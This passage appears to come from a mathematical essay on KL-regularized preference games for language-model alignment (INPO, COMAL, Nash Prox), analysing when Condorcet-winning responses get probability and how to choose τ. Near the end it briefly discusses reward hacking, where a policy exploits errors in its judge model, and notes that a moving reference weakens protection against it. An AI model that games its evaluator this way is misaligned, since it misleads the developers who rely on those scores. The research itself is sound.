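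Another result in the same comparison makes this harder to count as evidence against the Borda objective. The fixed-opponent model was trained to beat the reference model, but it did so 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the self-play model. It probably fell short because of how training went, or because the judge differed from the preference model used in training. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they present the experiments as an illustration of how to implement the approach. Nobody knows whether the summaries included a Condorcet winner, so the experiment can't show how much probability one received.

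### What regularization gives in return

The ICML paper might seem to contradict this. According to its abstract, regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, the solution of the unregularized game, while the Borda count fails key axioms even when regularized. The paper concludes that, on social-choice grounds, algorithms based on the von Neumann winner are preferable to the standard RLHF objective.

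The abstract does not name the axioms, but a KL penalty can't preserve exact Condorcet consistency, because the full-support argument rules it out at every positive τ. The regularized rule could still gain other properties. The equilibrium condition is enough to check several standard ones directly, whether or not they are among the paper's axioms.

The clearest gain is stability. Suppose two sets of preferences, P and P', differ by at most ε on every pair of responses, and let π and π' be the corresponding equilibria with the same τ and π_ref. Subtracting one equilibrium condition from the other, multiplying by π(y) − π'(y) and summing over y gives

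KL(π ‖ π') + KL(π' ‖ π) = (1/τ) Σ_y [π(y) − π'(y)] · [P(y ≻ π') − P'(y ≻ π')].

The terms involving P(y ≻ π) drop out because every policy wins half the time against itself. The right side is at most ε/τ times the sum of |π(y) − π'(y)|. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence, so the left side is at least the square of that sum. The sum is therefore at most ε/τ, and no single response's probability can change by more than ε/(2τ).

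Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use a similar bound for a general class of penalties. They study how to use incomplete comparison data to choose an AI system for a given task. They take the bound as a warning that errors in the estimated preferences carry over to the equilibrium, and that the effect can be large when the penalty is weak.

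Without a penalty, there is no such limit. If support for one of two responses falls from 51 to 49 percent, the unregularized game drops its probability from 1 to 0. At τ = 0.1 with an even reference model, its probability falls from 52.5 to 47.5 percent. Any rule that gives the Condorcet winner full mass has to jump this way when a majority changes sides, so no rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and continuous in the preferences. KL regularization therefore has to give up full mass on the winner to gain this stability.

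Stability also limits how much one labeler can achieve by misreporting. With n labelers, one labeler can change each share by at most 1/n, and therefore a response's probability by at most 1/(2nτ). For 1,000 labelers and τ = 0.1, that is half a percentage point. In the unregularized game, one labeler could decide which response gets all the probability if the majority were narrow enough.

The penalty also makes near-copies less of a problem. Suppose the best answer has two wordings that do equally well against everything else, and 51 percent of labelers prefer one to the other. Without the penalty, the preferred wording takes all the probability. In the regularized game, the gap between their win rates is 0.01 times their combined probability, so it is at most 0.01. If the reference model produces them equally often, then at τ = 0.1 the preferred wording gets at most 52.5 percent of their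 combined probability.

Population consistency also holds unchanged under the KL penalty. It requires that if two separate groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the combined population chooses it too. Suppose π satisfies the equilibrium condition for both groups, with the same τ and π_ref. The combined preferences are a weighted average of the two groups' preferences. Averaging the logarithms of the two conditions with the same weights gives the condition for the combined population, so π satisfies that condition as well.

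KL regularization breaks composition consistency. This property concerns groups of similar responses that all compare in the same way with everything outside the group, and it requires the split within such a group to be the same as if no other responses were available. Suppose one wording is preferred 60–40 to another, both are equally likely under the reference model, and τ = 0.1. If there are no other responses, the preferred wording gets 73.1 percent. If the two wordings together have only half the policy's probability, the preferred one gets 62.2 percent of that half. The penalty weakens the preference within the group because the two wordings are compared with each other less often.

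The KL penalty was bound to cause a loss of this kind. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proves that, among the probabilistic rules it considers, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency. Brandl and Brandt prove a version of the result for rules that return a single lottery. No rule can do better than the unregularized game on these two axioms, so any claim that regularization helps must rest on other properties, such as stability.

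KL regularization weakens the unanimity property. If every labeler ranks y above y', then y does at least as well as y' against every third response and wins their direct comparison. So y has a higher win rate against the policy than y' does, and the game multiplies its probability by a larger factor at every τ. But y' keeps some probability, whereas the unregularized game gives it none. RLHF with free rewards has the same weaker property, because y also has the higher Borda score.

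## How far from the reference model must a policy move to favour the winner?

The same KL strength τ moves a policy by different amounts under RLHF and in the preference game, but the KL divergence from π_ref measures both movements on the same scale. Any policy that produces the Condorcet winner more often than the reference model does must have a nonzero divergence, whatever method trained it.

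### The least divergence for a given share

Let q = π_ref(y*) be the winner's share under the reference model, and let p be its share under some policy π. The divergence splits into a part for the choice between y* and everything else, and a part for the choice among the remaining responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + (1 − p) KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref).

As before, ρ and ρ_ref are the two policies with y* removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The last term is never negative, so the first two terms give the minimum divergence for a policy with share p. A policy reaches this minimum by scaling down the reference probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. When p = 1, the minimum is log(1/q). For q = 1/3, as in the running example with a uniform reference model, the minimum values are as follows.

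| Winner's share p | Least KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 |
| 0.75 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 0.704 |
| 0.99 | 1.036 |
| 0.999 | 1.090 |
| 1 | 1.099 |

A policy can put all its probability on the winner at a finite KL divergence from the reference model, and going from 99 to 100 percent adds only 0.063 to the minimum divergence. But the slope of that minimum, log[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)], grows without limit as p approaches 1. It is 5.3 at p = 0.99 and 7.6 at p = 0.999. The gain in reward or win rate per unit of probability stays bounded, so for any τ above zero the policy stops short of putting all its probability on the winner.

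The required KL divergence from the reference model grows only logarithmically as the winner gets rarer. A policy that always produces the winner has a divergence of 6.9 nats if the reference model produces that response once in a thousand samples, and 13.8 nats if it does so once in a million.

### A guarantee from one deviation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, point out that the equilibrium policy of the regularized game scores at least one half against any other policy when the payoff includes both KL terms. They conclude that its actual win rate is also at least one half if the KL terms are negligible. To find out how small those terms must be, let one player deviate by always producing y*. This policy's divergence from π_ref is log(1/q), and at equilibrium the deviation can't pay, so

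P(y* ≻ π) − τ log(1/q) + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 1/2.

The winner beats every rival by at least δ, so P(y* ≻ π) is at least 1/2 + δ(1 − π(y*)). Rearranging gives

1 − π(y*) ≤ τ [log(1/q) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / δ ≤ τ log(1/q) / δ.

The table compares both bounds with the exact equilibrium of the running example.

| τ | Exact mass off the winner | Bound with the KL term | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.799 | above 1 |
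| 0.05 | 0.172 | 0.266 | 0.549 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.220 |
| 0.01 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 | 0.110 |

At τ = 0.01, the simple bound is about 1,200 times too large. It penalises the deviating player for the whole distance from π_ref to y*, although the equilibrium policy has already moved most of that distance. The bound with the KL term accounts for this and is close to the exact value when τ is small. Computing it requires the trained policy's divergence, which developers can estimate from samples.

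The same steps also give a bound for imperfectly trained policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's error by how far its regularized payoff can fall below one half against the worst-case opponent. If that error is ε, the policy puts a probability of at most [ε + τ log(1/q)]/δ on responses other than the winner. With a margin of 0.1, an error of 0.01 can lower the winner's probability by ten percentage points, and lowering τ doesn't undo that loss.

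### How fast the rivals disappear

The simple bound falls only in proportion to τ, while the exact mass off the winner falls much faster. Written as a ratio, the earlier equation comparing y* with a rival y is

π(y)/π(y*) = [π_ref(y)/q] · exp(−[P(y* ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π)]/τ).

Let δ_y = P(y* ≻ y) − 1/2 be the winner's margin over that rival. As τ approaches 0, the policy approaches y*. The win rate P(y* ≻ π) then approaches 1/2, and P(y ≻ π) approaches 1/2 − δ_y, so the difference in the exponent approaches δ_y. The error in this difference is at most proportional to the mass off the winner. That mass falls at least as fast as exp(−δ/τ), so the error still vanishes after division by τ. For small τ, therefore,

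π(y)/π(y*) ≈ [π_ref(y)/q] · exp(−δ_y/τ).

How fast a rival disappears as τ falls depends only on the margin by which it loses to the winner. If the reference model produces the two equally often, then at τ = 0.05 a rival that loses by 0.4 appears 0.03 percent as often as the winner, and one that loses by 0.1 appears 13.5 percent as often.

In the running example, y3 beats both y1 and y2 by 0.1, so their probabilities shrink relative to y3's at the same rate as τ falls, even though everyone prefers y1 to y2. At τ = 0.02, the approximation gives each of them 0.0067 times y3's probability, while the exact values are 0.0077 for y1 and 0.0056 for y2. At τ = 0.01, the approximate and exact values all round to 0.00005.

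A rule for choosing τ follows from the earlier result that the game multiplies the winner's odds by at least exp(δ/τ). The winner is sure to get at least half the probability if

τ ≤ δ / log[(1 − q)/q].

When q is small, τ must be below roughly δ/log(1/q), where δ is the margin and 1/q measures how rare the winner is. Guaranteeing the winner a probability of 99 percent instead of half adds log 99, or about 4.6, to the denominator.

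This limit is exact when the winner beats every rival by the same margin δ and the rivals all tie with one another. In other cases the winner can reach a probability of one half at a larger τ, because it beats some rivals by more than δ or because some rivals beat others, which shifts probability unevenly among them.

### A long text

Suppose the Condorcet winner is a single answer of 200 tokens (words or word fragments). If the reference model gives each token a probability of about 37 percent, then q is about e^(−200). With δ = 0.1, the rule requires τ to be about 0.1/200 = 0.0005.

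The change around this value is abrupt. The table assumes the case where the rule is exact.

| τ | Winner's share |
|---|---|
| 0.00055 | about 1 in 79 million |
| 0.00051 | 1.9% |
| 0.00050 | 50% |
| 0.00049 | 98.3% |

The policy is just as sensitive to the margin. At τ = 0.0005, the winner gets 1.8 percent with a margin of 0.098 and 98.2 percent with a margin of 0.102. If two labellers in a thousand changed sides, the winner's probability could move from either of these values to about 50 percent. The regularized game protects against such jumps when τ is moderate, but offers little protection when τ is small enough to favour a single long text.

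However large the margin, the game can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/τ), because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and the normalizing constant in the equilibrium condition is at least 1. Even if every labeler preferred this text to all others, it could get half the probability only if τ were at most about 0.005.

Ye and colleagues cite RLHF runs by Bai and coauthors in which the average ratio between the trained and original probabilities exceeded e^25. Putting all the probability on the 200-token text requires a divergence of 200, and with a divergence of 25, no method could give that text a probability above about 12.7 percent. Selecting the best of n samples moves a policy even less, since its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples.

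Ye and colleagues measured a divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, so a divergence of 200 is not extraordinary. But neither model concentrates its probability on a single text. Two policies can be far apart because each spreads its probability over texts that the other seldom produces.

The text is also hard to find, because training samples responses from the current policy, and the reference model would produce this one only about once in e^200 samples. The policy can approach it only by generalizing from other texts. The convergence guarantee of Munos and colleagues requires 8 million steps at τ = 0.01 and would require 3.2 billion at τ = 0.0005. Tiapkin and colleagues analyze neural-network policies, and their guarantee for simple self-play holds only if τ is large enough compared with constants that describe the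 network. They remove that condition by also penalizing departures from an earlier version of the policy being trained.

### Counting answers instead of texts

A developer seldom cares about one exact text, so let W be the set of all texts that express the winning answer. Suppose labelers are indifferent among the texts in W, and each text in W beats every text outside it by at least δ. The calculations then hold for W, with q replaced by q_W, the probability that the reference model produces a text in W. For the deviation argument, the player switches to π_ref restricted to W, whose divergence from π_ref is log(1/q_W). The odds of W also rise by a factor of at least exp(δ/τ).

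If the reference model gives the winning answer in some wording 20 percent of the time, a policy that always gives it must diverge from the reference model by at least log 5, or about 1.6, compared with 200 for one exact text. With δ = 0.1, the rule requires τ below about 0.07, and τ = 0.0167 guarantees the answer a 99 percent share. The second value is more than 30 times the one required for an exact text.

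Both calculations can describe the same policy. At τ = 0.0167 the model gives the winning answer almost every time, but each particular wording is still extremely unlikely. Every text in W is at most about five times as probable as under π_ref.

Real labelers prefer some wordings to others, but the penalty limits the effect of slight preferences between near-copies. At τ = 0.0167, a 51–49 preference between two otherwise equal wordings changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of at most 1.8. So if τ is small compared with the margins between answers, but not with the margins between wordings, the penalty lets the policy favor the best answer without forcing one phrasing of it.

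But the assumption about W is strong. A clumsy version of the best answer may well lose to a polished version of the second-best, in which case W doesn't beat everything outside it. For a short factual question, W could exclude the clumsy versions and still have a sizable q_W. When the prompt asks for a poem, it's harder to say which texts belong together.

### Values of τ in published experiments

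In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 for the game and chose 0.008. Their penalty uses the log-probability of the whole summary, so the rule applies directly. With a margin of 0.1, τ = 0.008 is small enough for a winner with log(1/q) up to 12.5, which the reference model gives at least once in about 270,000 samples. An answer could plausibly be that common if all its wordings are counted together. But a single text with q = e^(−200) would end up with a probability of at most e^(−75), even with unanimous support.

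Zhang and colleagues used a weaker penalty, with τ of about 0.0017. At a margin of 0.1, the rule allows log(1/q) up to 60. But the rule applies at equilibrium, and they trained for only three rounds. Each round also penalizes divergence from the current policy, with a weight three times as large as τ. An exact update keeps two thirds of the policy's existing log-probability changes from π_ref and adds new ones based on the current win rates. If the win rates stayed constant, three exact updates would produce 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of the equilibrium changes. The actual updates were approximate, because each round trained a network on the best and worst of eight sampled responses per prompt.

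They also set τ to zero while keeping the penalty for leaving the current policy. With a preference model supplying the labels, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 42.6 to 41.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 37.8 to 36.5. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed set of answers. This average win rate could fall even if the Condorcet winners became more likely, but the drop in scores still gives developers a reason not to make τ as small as possible.

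Ye and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which look far larger than they are because the implementation averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response. For two responses of N tokens each, this is equivalent to dividing the coefficient by N, so 0.1 corresponds to a whole-text τ of 0.0005 when N is 200. If the responses differ in length, no single τ is equivalent. They averaged because training without averaging usually failed to converge.

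In offline IPO training, the weakest of the three penalties tested worked best. The policy trained with a coefficient of 0.1 beat the policy trained with 0.5 in 67.3 percent of comparisons and the one trained with 1.0 in 76.9 percent. The judge was the same preference model that had labeled the training data, so these win rates measure how well each policy fitted that model, including any errors it makes.

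### The two methods at equal KL

Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.05 for their RLHF baseline, about six times the value they used for the game. A larger τ is expected for RLHF because rewards and win rates are on different scales. With two responses and a 60–40 majority, RLHF at τ = 0.405 produces the same policy as the game at τ = 0.1, a ratio of about 4. This ratio grows with the size of the majority, reaching about 5.5 for a 90–10 split.

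With only two responses, if both methods favor the winner, equal divergence means equal policies. With three or more, the methods can have the same divergence but shift probability to different responses. The next table compares the two methods at equal divergence in the running example, using the rewards fitted under uniform sampling. The second column gives the largest share that any policy with that divergence could give y3.

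| KL from π_ref | Largest possible share of y3 | Game: share of y3 | RLHF: share of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.044 | 0.48 | 0.40 (τ = 0.433) | 0.37 (τ ≈ 2.08) |
| 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.64 (τ = 0.1) | 0.35 (τ ≈ 0.565) |
| 0.567 | 0.85 | 0.83 (τ = 0.05) | 0.22 (τ ≈ 0.238) |
| 1.020 | 0.99 | 0.99 (τ = 0.02) | 0.02 (τ ≈ 0.073) |

At a divergence of 0.30, the game gives the Condorcet winner, y3, almost twice the share that RLHF does. Most of RLHF's divergence comes from raising y1, and RLHF gives y3 at most 0.38 at any τ. In the earlier comparison at τ = 1, RLHF gave y3 slightly more than the game did, but RLHF had moved much further from π_ref. Raising RLHF's τ to about 4.7 matches the game's divergence of about 0.01, and y3 then gets 0.353 from RLHF and 0.359 from the game.

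The game doesn't reach the largest possible share of y3 either. At a divergence of 0.30, the policy with the largest share of y3 puts about 14 percent on each of y1 and y2. The game's policy puts 31 percent on y1 and 5 percent on y2, because it also reflects the unanimous preference between them.

Labelers would still prefer the game's policy. If another policy π' has no larger a divergence than the equilibrium policy π, the equilibrium inequality reduces to P(π' ≻ π) ≤ 1/2. So no policy that stays as close to the reference model can beat the game's solution more than half the time. In this example, the game's policy beats the one with the largest share of y3 in 51.1 percent of comparisons, and the RLHF policy in 51.9 percent. (Halpern and colleagues compare policies at equal divergence too, for a guarantee about welfare.)

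As in the unregularized case, the reward fit causes the gap between the two methods. Suppose labelers had compared y1 and y3 equally often and had almost never seen y2. The fitted reward for y3 would then exceed y1's by about 0.41 and y2's by about 1.60. With these rewards and the same uniform reference model, RLHF at a divergence of 0.30 would give y3 a share of 0.63, close to the game's 0.64.

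## Can another regularizer or a moving reference restore full mass?

In the KL-regularized game, the Condorcet winner gets all the probability only if the reference model already gave it all. This happens because of the KL penalty's shape and because the reference stays fixed while the policy changes. A penalty with a different shape can give the winner all the probability at a positive τ, and letting the reference move can bring the winner's share as close to 1 as the developer likes.

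### The slope of the penalty at zero

A response y contributes π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to the KL divergence. The slope of this term, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1, goes to minus infinity as π(y) approaches 0, while the win rate falls only at a bounded rate as π(y) increases. If a policy never produces y, giving y a small enough probability therefore improves the objective for any τ above zero.

The squared distance has a finite slope at zero. Suppose each player pays (τ/2)·‖π − π_ref‖², where ‖π − π_ref‖² is the sum of [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² over all responses. If both players always produce y* and one of them moves a small probability ε to a rival y, that player's win rate falls by εδ_y. The penalty falls by about ετ[1 − π_ref(y*) + π_ref(y)]. So the move doesn't pay if

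δ_y ≥ τ·[1 − π_ref(y*) + π_ref(y)].

Each player's objective is strictly concave in that player's own policy, so if no small change to the policy improves the objective, no large change does either. The winner therefore keeps full mass exactly when the inequality holds for every rival, and strict concavity makes this the only equilibrium.

In the running example with a uniform reference model, the bracket equals 1 for both rivals and both margins are 0.1. So y3 has full mass for every τ up to 0.1.

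| τ (squared distance) | y1 | y2 | y3 (winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0.446 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

(These values of τ are not comparable with those for KL.)

At a fixed τ, this game is still not Condorcet-consistent, because a winner with a small margin gets less than all of the probability. With two responses and a reference model that gives them equal probability, the winner's share is 1/2 + δ/(2τ) until it reaches 1 at δ = τ. At τ = 0.1, a response preferred 51–49 gets 55 percent. The advantage is that the share changes continuously with the preferences.

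A different penalty doesn't correct a wrong reward either. If the rewards were fitted under uniform sampling, RLHF with the squared-distance penalty would put all its probability on y1 for τ up to about 0.305.

### Why language models still use KL

The squared distance is one of many strongly convex penalties, which curve upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how quickly a learner can solve the game with such penalties. They assume that preferences depend on features of the two responses through a formula that allows cycles. They prove that if a policy solves the game for estimated preferences, its worst-case payoff under the true preferences falls short of one half by at most a constant times the squared estimation error. When the data cover all the features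 well, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like (log T)².

Earlier proofs of such fast rates used the closed-form policy that KL provides, while this one needs only strong convexity. The theorems are about the speed of learning and don't determine which responses get zero probability.

These bounds still have better constants for KL when there are many responses. Lee and colleagues measure curvature relative to the sum of absolute differences between two policies. By Pinsker's inequality, KL then has a curvature of at least 1 for any number of responses. Half the squared distance has a curvature of only 1/n for n responses, so its guarantee becomes very weak when the responses are whole texts.

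The squared distance also adds little penalty for texts that are rare under the reference model. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability widely and produces a certain text with probability e^(−200). If a policy produces that text 1 percent of the time and otherwise follows the reference model, the squared-distance penalty is about 0.00005τ, while the KL penalty is about 1.9τ. By the condition above, any τ up to δ/2 gives the Condorcet winner full mass, however rare it is. This helps if the preference estimates are right, but the penalty does little to keep the policy from choosing a strange text that the preference model overrates.

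The alternatives that Lee and colleagues list include Tsallis entropy, which can encourage sparse policies, and the chi-squared divergence, which can mitigate over-optimization. The chi-squared penalty (τ/2)·Σ_y [π(y) − π_ref(y)]²/π_ref(y) does depend on how rare a response is under π_ref. By the same argument as before, full mass requires δ_y ≥ τ/π_ref(y*), which means τ can be at most 0.033 in the running example. For a text with probability e^(−200), the required τ is too small to be useful.

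KL is also convenient to compute with. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula for the updated policy contains a normalizing constant that is infeasible to compute because it depends on all possible texts. With KL, the constant cancels in the log-probability ratio of two responses, so training needs only sampled pairs. With the squared distance, the best reply to an opponent π' is max(0, π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π')/τ − c), where c depends on all the texts and determines which of them get zero probability. An ordinary language model couldn't assign those zeros anyway, because its softmax gives every token a positive probability.

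### Making each solution the next reference

A developer can instead keep the KL penalty and move the reference. Each round solves the regularized game, and its solution becomes the reference for the next round. Let π_k be the policy after round k and p_k the winner's share under it. The identity for the winner's share, with π_k as the reference, gives

log(p_{k+1}/p_k) = [P(y* ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2]/τ + KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) ≥ δ(1 − p_{k+1})/τ.

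The right side is positive while the winner's share is below 1, so the share rises every round. Since it can't exceed 1, it must converge, and log(p_{k+1}/p_k) tends to 0. By the inequality, 1 − p_{k+1} also tends to 0, so the winner's share tends to 1 at any fixed τ, provided the original reference model gave the winner some probability.

Each round multiplies the winner's odds by at least exp(δ/τ), so K rounds give the same guarantee as a single game with strength τ/K. The table shows the running example at τ = 1, starting from a uniform reference model.

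| Round | y1 | y2 | y3 (winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.270 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.214 | 0.385 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.130 | 0.437 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.028 | 0.591 |
| 20 | 0.199 | 0.003 | 0.797 |
| 53 | 0.009 | below 0.001 | 0.991 |

With τ = 0.1, the winner passes 99 percent in the fifth round.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proposes this procedure for language models and proves that the policy converges to a Nash equilibrium of the unregularized game. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. When there is a Condorcet winner, that assumption fails, because the only equilibrium gives every other response zero probability.

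*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for essentially the same procedure under the weaker assumption that the initial policy gives every response some probability. It shows that the KL divergence from the nearest equilibrium to the policy falls every round. When the only equilibrium always produces y*, that divergence is −log π(y*), so the result agrees with the derivation above. Both papers also cover rounds that training solves only approximately.

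When there is a Condorcet winner, one small update per round can be enough. Repeated IPO, with the latest policy as both opponent and reference, amounts to the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/ω),

where ω is the weight on the penalty for leaving the current policy. Let p be the winner's current share. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 over the policy's own responses, so by Hoeffding's lemma the logarithm of the normalizing constant is at most 1/(2ω) + 1/(8ω²). The winner's log-share then rises by at least δ(1 − p)/ω − 1/(8ω²). Once 1 − p is below 2δ, the winner also has a higher win rate than every rival and keeps gaining. If ω exceeds 1/(16δ²), which is 6.25 for δ = 0.1, these two facts together take the share to 1.

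Without a Condorcet winner, these small updates can cycle. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested several methods on a preference cycle among three responses, with majorities of 90, 90 and 80 percent. Repeated IPO cycled away from the equilibrium, while the procedure with full rounds converged to it.

### Methods that keep the original reference

Some methods use a moving anchor for stability but keep the penalty for deviating from π_ref. They are designed to find the regularized equilibrium, so they don't restore full mass to the Condorcet-winning response.

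Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from π_ref. In each round, the current policy π_t generates pairs of responses, and a preference model or reward model labels the better one. Training then fits a new policy to the labels with a squared loss on log-probability ratios. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest at

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/ω) · π_t(y)^(1 − τ/ω) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/ω).

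INPO's labels only need to record which response won, because averaging them recovers the win rates. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t turns its update into the equilibrium condition at strength τ, for any ω. INPO therefore approaches the same policy as any other solver of that game.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if ω grows suitably during training, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)). Here C is at least 1 and depends on how far log-probabilities can move from the reference. With three updates and the experiments' τ of about 0.0017, the bound exceeds two million, so it guarantees nothing about those runs.

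The experiments started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 16.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 10.2 on Arena-Hard. With labels from a preference model, INPO reached 42.6 and 37.8, compared with 28.5 and 29.6 for repeated DPO. INPO also beat repeated DPO on AlpacaEval, 37.6 to 28.3, when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the labels. With such labels the Condorcet winner also has the highest reward, so INPO's advantage there can't come from finding Condorcet winners that don't have the highest reward.

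Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty to the regularized game. At each outer step k, they find the equilibrium of a game in which each player's penalty is τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ω·KL(π ‖ π_k). The two terms are equivalent to one penalty of strength τ + ω toward a weighted geometric average of π_ref and π_k. When the policy stops changing, the second penalty is zero, so the final policy is again the regularized equilibrium. If each game is solved exactly, the KL divergence from that equilibrium to the policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2ω) per step. A larger ω makes each game easier to solve but slows this convergence.

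Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces π_k with a running average of the model's past parameters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used a separate 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. Nash Prox won 94.3 percent of comparisons with the starting model, 56.3 percent with online IPO and 53.4 percent with online DPO. The last two figures have 99.9 percent confidence intervals of about ±1.7 percentage points. Online IPO is nearly the same method without the second penalty, so Nash Prox's win over it supports the claim that the penalty helps training.

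### Experiments with a moving reference

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used INPO to solve each round's game. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 18 iterations, replacing the reference after every six. The labels came from an equal mixture of two reward models, which simulated disagreement among annotators and also evaluated the results.

| Win rate of the moving-reference model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
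|---|---|---|
| against the starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| against DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| against repeated IPO | 60.3% | 56.9% |
| against INPO with a fixed reference | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Llama table uses the best checkpoints for INPO and repeated IPO because both deteriorated after six iterations. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the reference, because the researchers made the penalty toward the current policy 50 times stronger when they first replaced it. If τ rose in proportion, as their settings suggest, the odds bound would guarantee only 1/25 of the first round's gain in log-odds from the second and third rounds together. The Qwen runs are a cleaner test because all the methods kept the same penalty strength throughout.

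These results don't test whether a Condorcet winner's share approaches 1, because the experiments ran for at most three rounds and had no known Condorcet winners. They show that the final policy often beats its competitors, which is closer to what the game's theory predicts than a high score against one fixed opponent. Against the starting Llama model, fixed-reference INPO did slightly better, at 92.9 percent.

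### Moving the reference in RLHF

With a fixed reward, moving the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. After K rounds, the RLHF policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K·r(y)/τ), which is the solution of a single round at strength τ/K. In the running example, y1 has the highest reward, so its probability tends to 1 as K grows.

Refitting the reward can change this. One round at τ = 1, starting from uniform sampling, leaves y2 at 10.9 percent. If the developer then collects new comparisons between responses drawn from this policy, the refitted reward ranks y3 first, about 0.19 above y1, because y2 is below the 20 percent threshold.

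If the developer keeps refitting with the latest policy as the reference, y3 becomes the most probable response in the third round, and its share then tends to 1. Since y2 always has the lowest Borda score, its share keeps falling, and y3's reward stays at least 0.18 above y1's.

This calculation assumes unlimited comparisons. At τ = 0.02, the first round would leave y3 with a probability of about one in four million, so new samples would almost never include it. Repeated refitting can also fail to converge. In the first version of *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran repeated DPO on the three-response cycle. Each round moved almost all the probability to one response, and the new comparisons then favored another, so the policy kept cycling. That experiment had no Condorcet winner, and the five-labeler example is a single case, so neither shows how often refitting would find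 a winner.

### What the original reference protects against

In INPO, Zhang and colleagues penalize distance from the current policy to keep training stable, and distance from π_ref to help prevent reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the model that judges it. A moving reference still keeps training stable but gradually loses the protection against reward hacking. If the preference model mistakenly gives a bad response a slight majority over every other response, repeated rounds drive that response's share toward 1.

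A moving reference also amplifies small but real preferences. In the earlier example of two wordings that split labelers 51–49, a fixed reference at τ = 0.1 limits the preferred wording to 52.5 percent of their combined probability. If the two together hold nearly all the probability, a moving reference gives the preferred wording about 73 percent after ten rounds and more than 99 percent after fifty. Each round also weakens the limits on how much one labeler or a small estimation error can change the result.

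Repeated IPO replaces its reference at every iteration. In the 2024 experiments with a smaller Qwen model, its outputs quickly grew longer, and its win rate fell behind those of the other methods after the first pass through the prompts. The method that replaced the reference less often kept improving until the sixth of seven passes.

The Llama model trained with a moving reference also kept most of its general abilities. Training raised its score from 77.0 to 77.5 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), but lowered it from 79.2 to 77.2 on programming (HumanEval) and from 66.4 to 63.3 on difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). INPO with a fixed reference scored 73.0, 77.4 and 61.7. These benchmarks would reveal a broad loss of ability, but they don't test for rare responses that the preference model overrates.

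## How often is there a Condorcet winner, and should it get all the mass?

The results so far show whether training finds a Condorcet winner when one exists. Some prompts may not have one. Even when there is one, critics dispute that a model should give it every time.

### Random rankings

Liu and colleagues calculate how likely a Condorcet winner is when m labelers independently rank n responses at random. They use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeler fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With equal weights, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture. If m is fixed at three or more and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls like

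n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three labelers, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−1) for any even number. Lisa Sauermann had established the rate for equal weights and odd m in 2022. The new result extends it to unequal weights.

A rough argument explains the rate for three labelers with equal weights. Suppose a response is among the top √n in all three rankings. A rival beats it only if at least two labelers rank the rival higher, which happens with probability at most about 3/n. With n rivals, there is a fair chance that none beats it. A given response is this high in all three rankings with probability n^(−3/2), so the expected number of such responses is n × n^(−3/2), or n^(−1/2).

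The full calculation for this case gives a chance of about 2.78/√n when n is large. The table shows the chance for several values of n.

| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner, three labelers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% |
| 4 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 67.6% |
| 100 | about 26% |
| 1,000 | about 9% |

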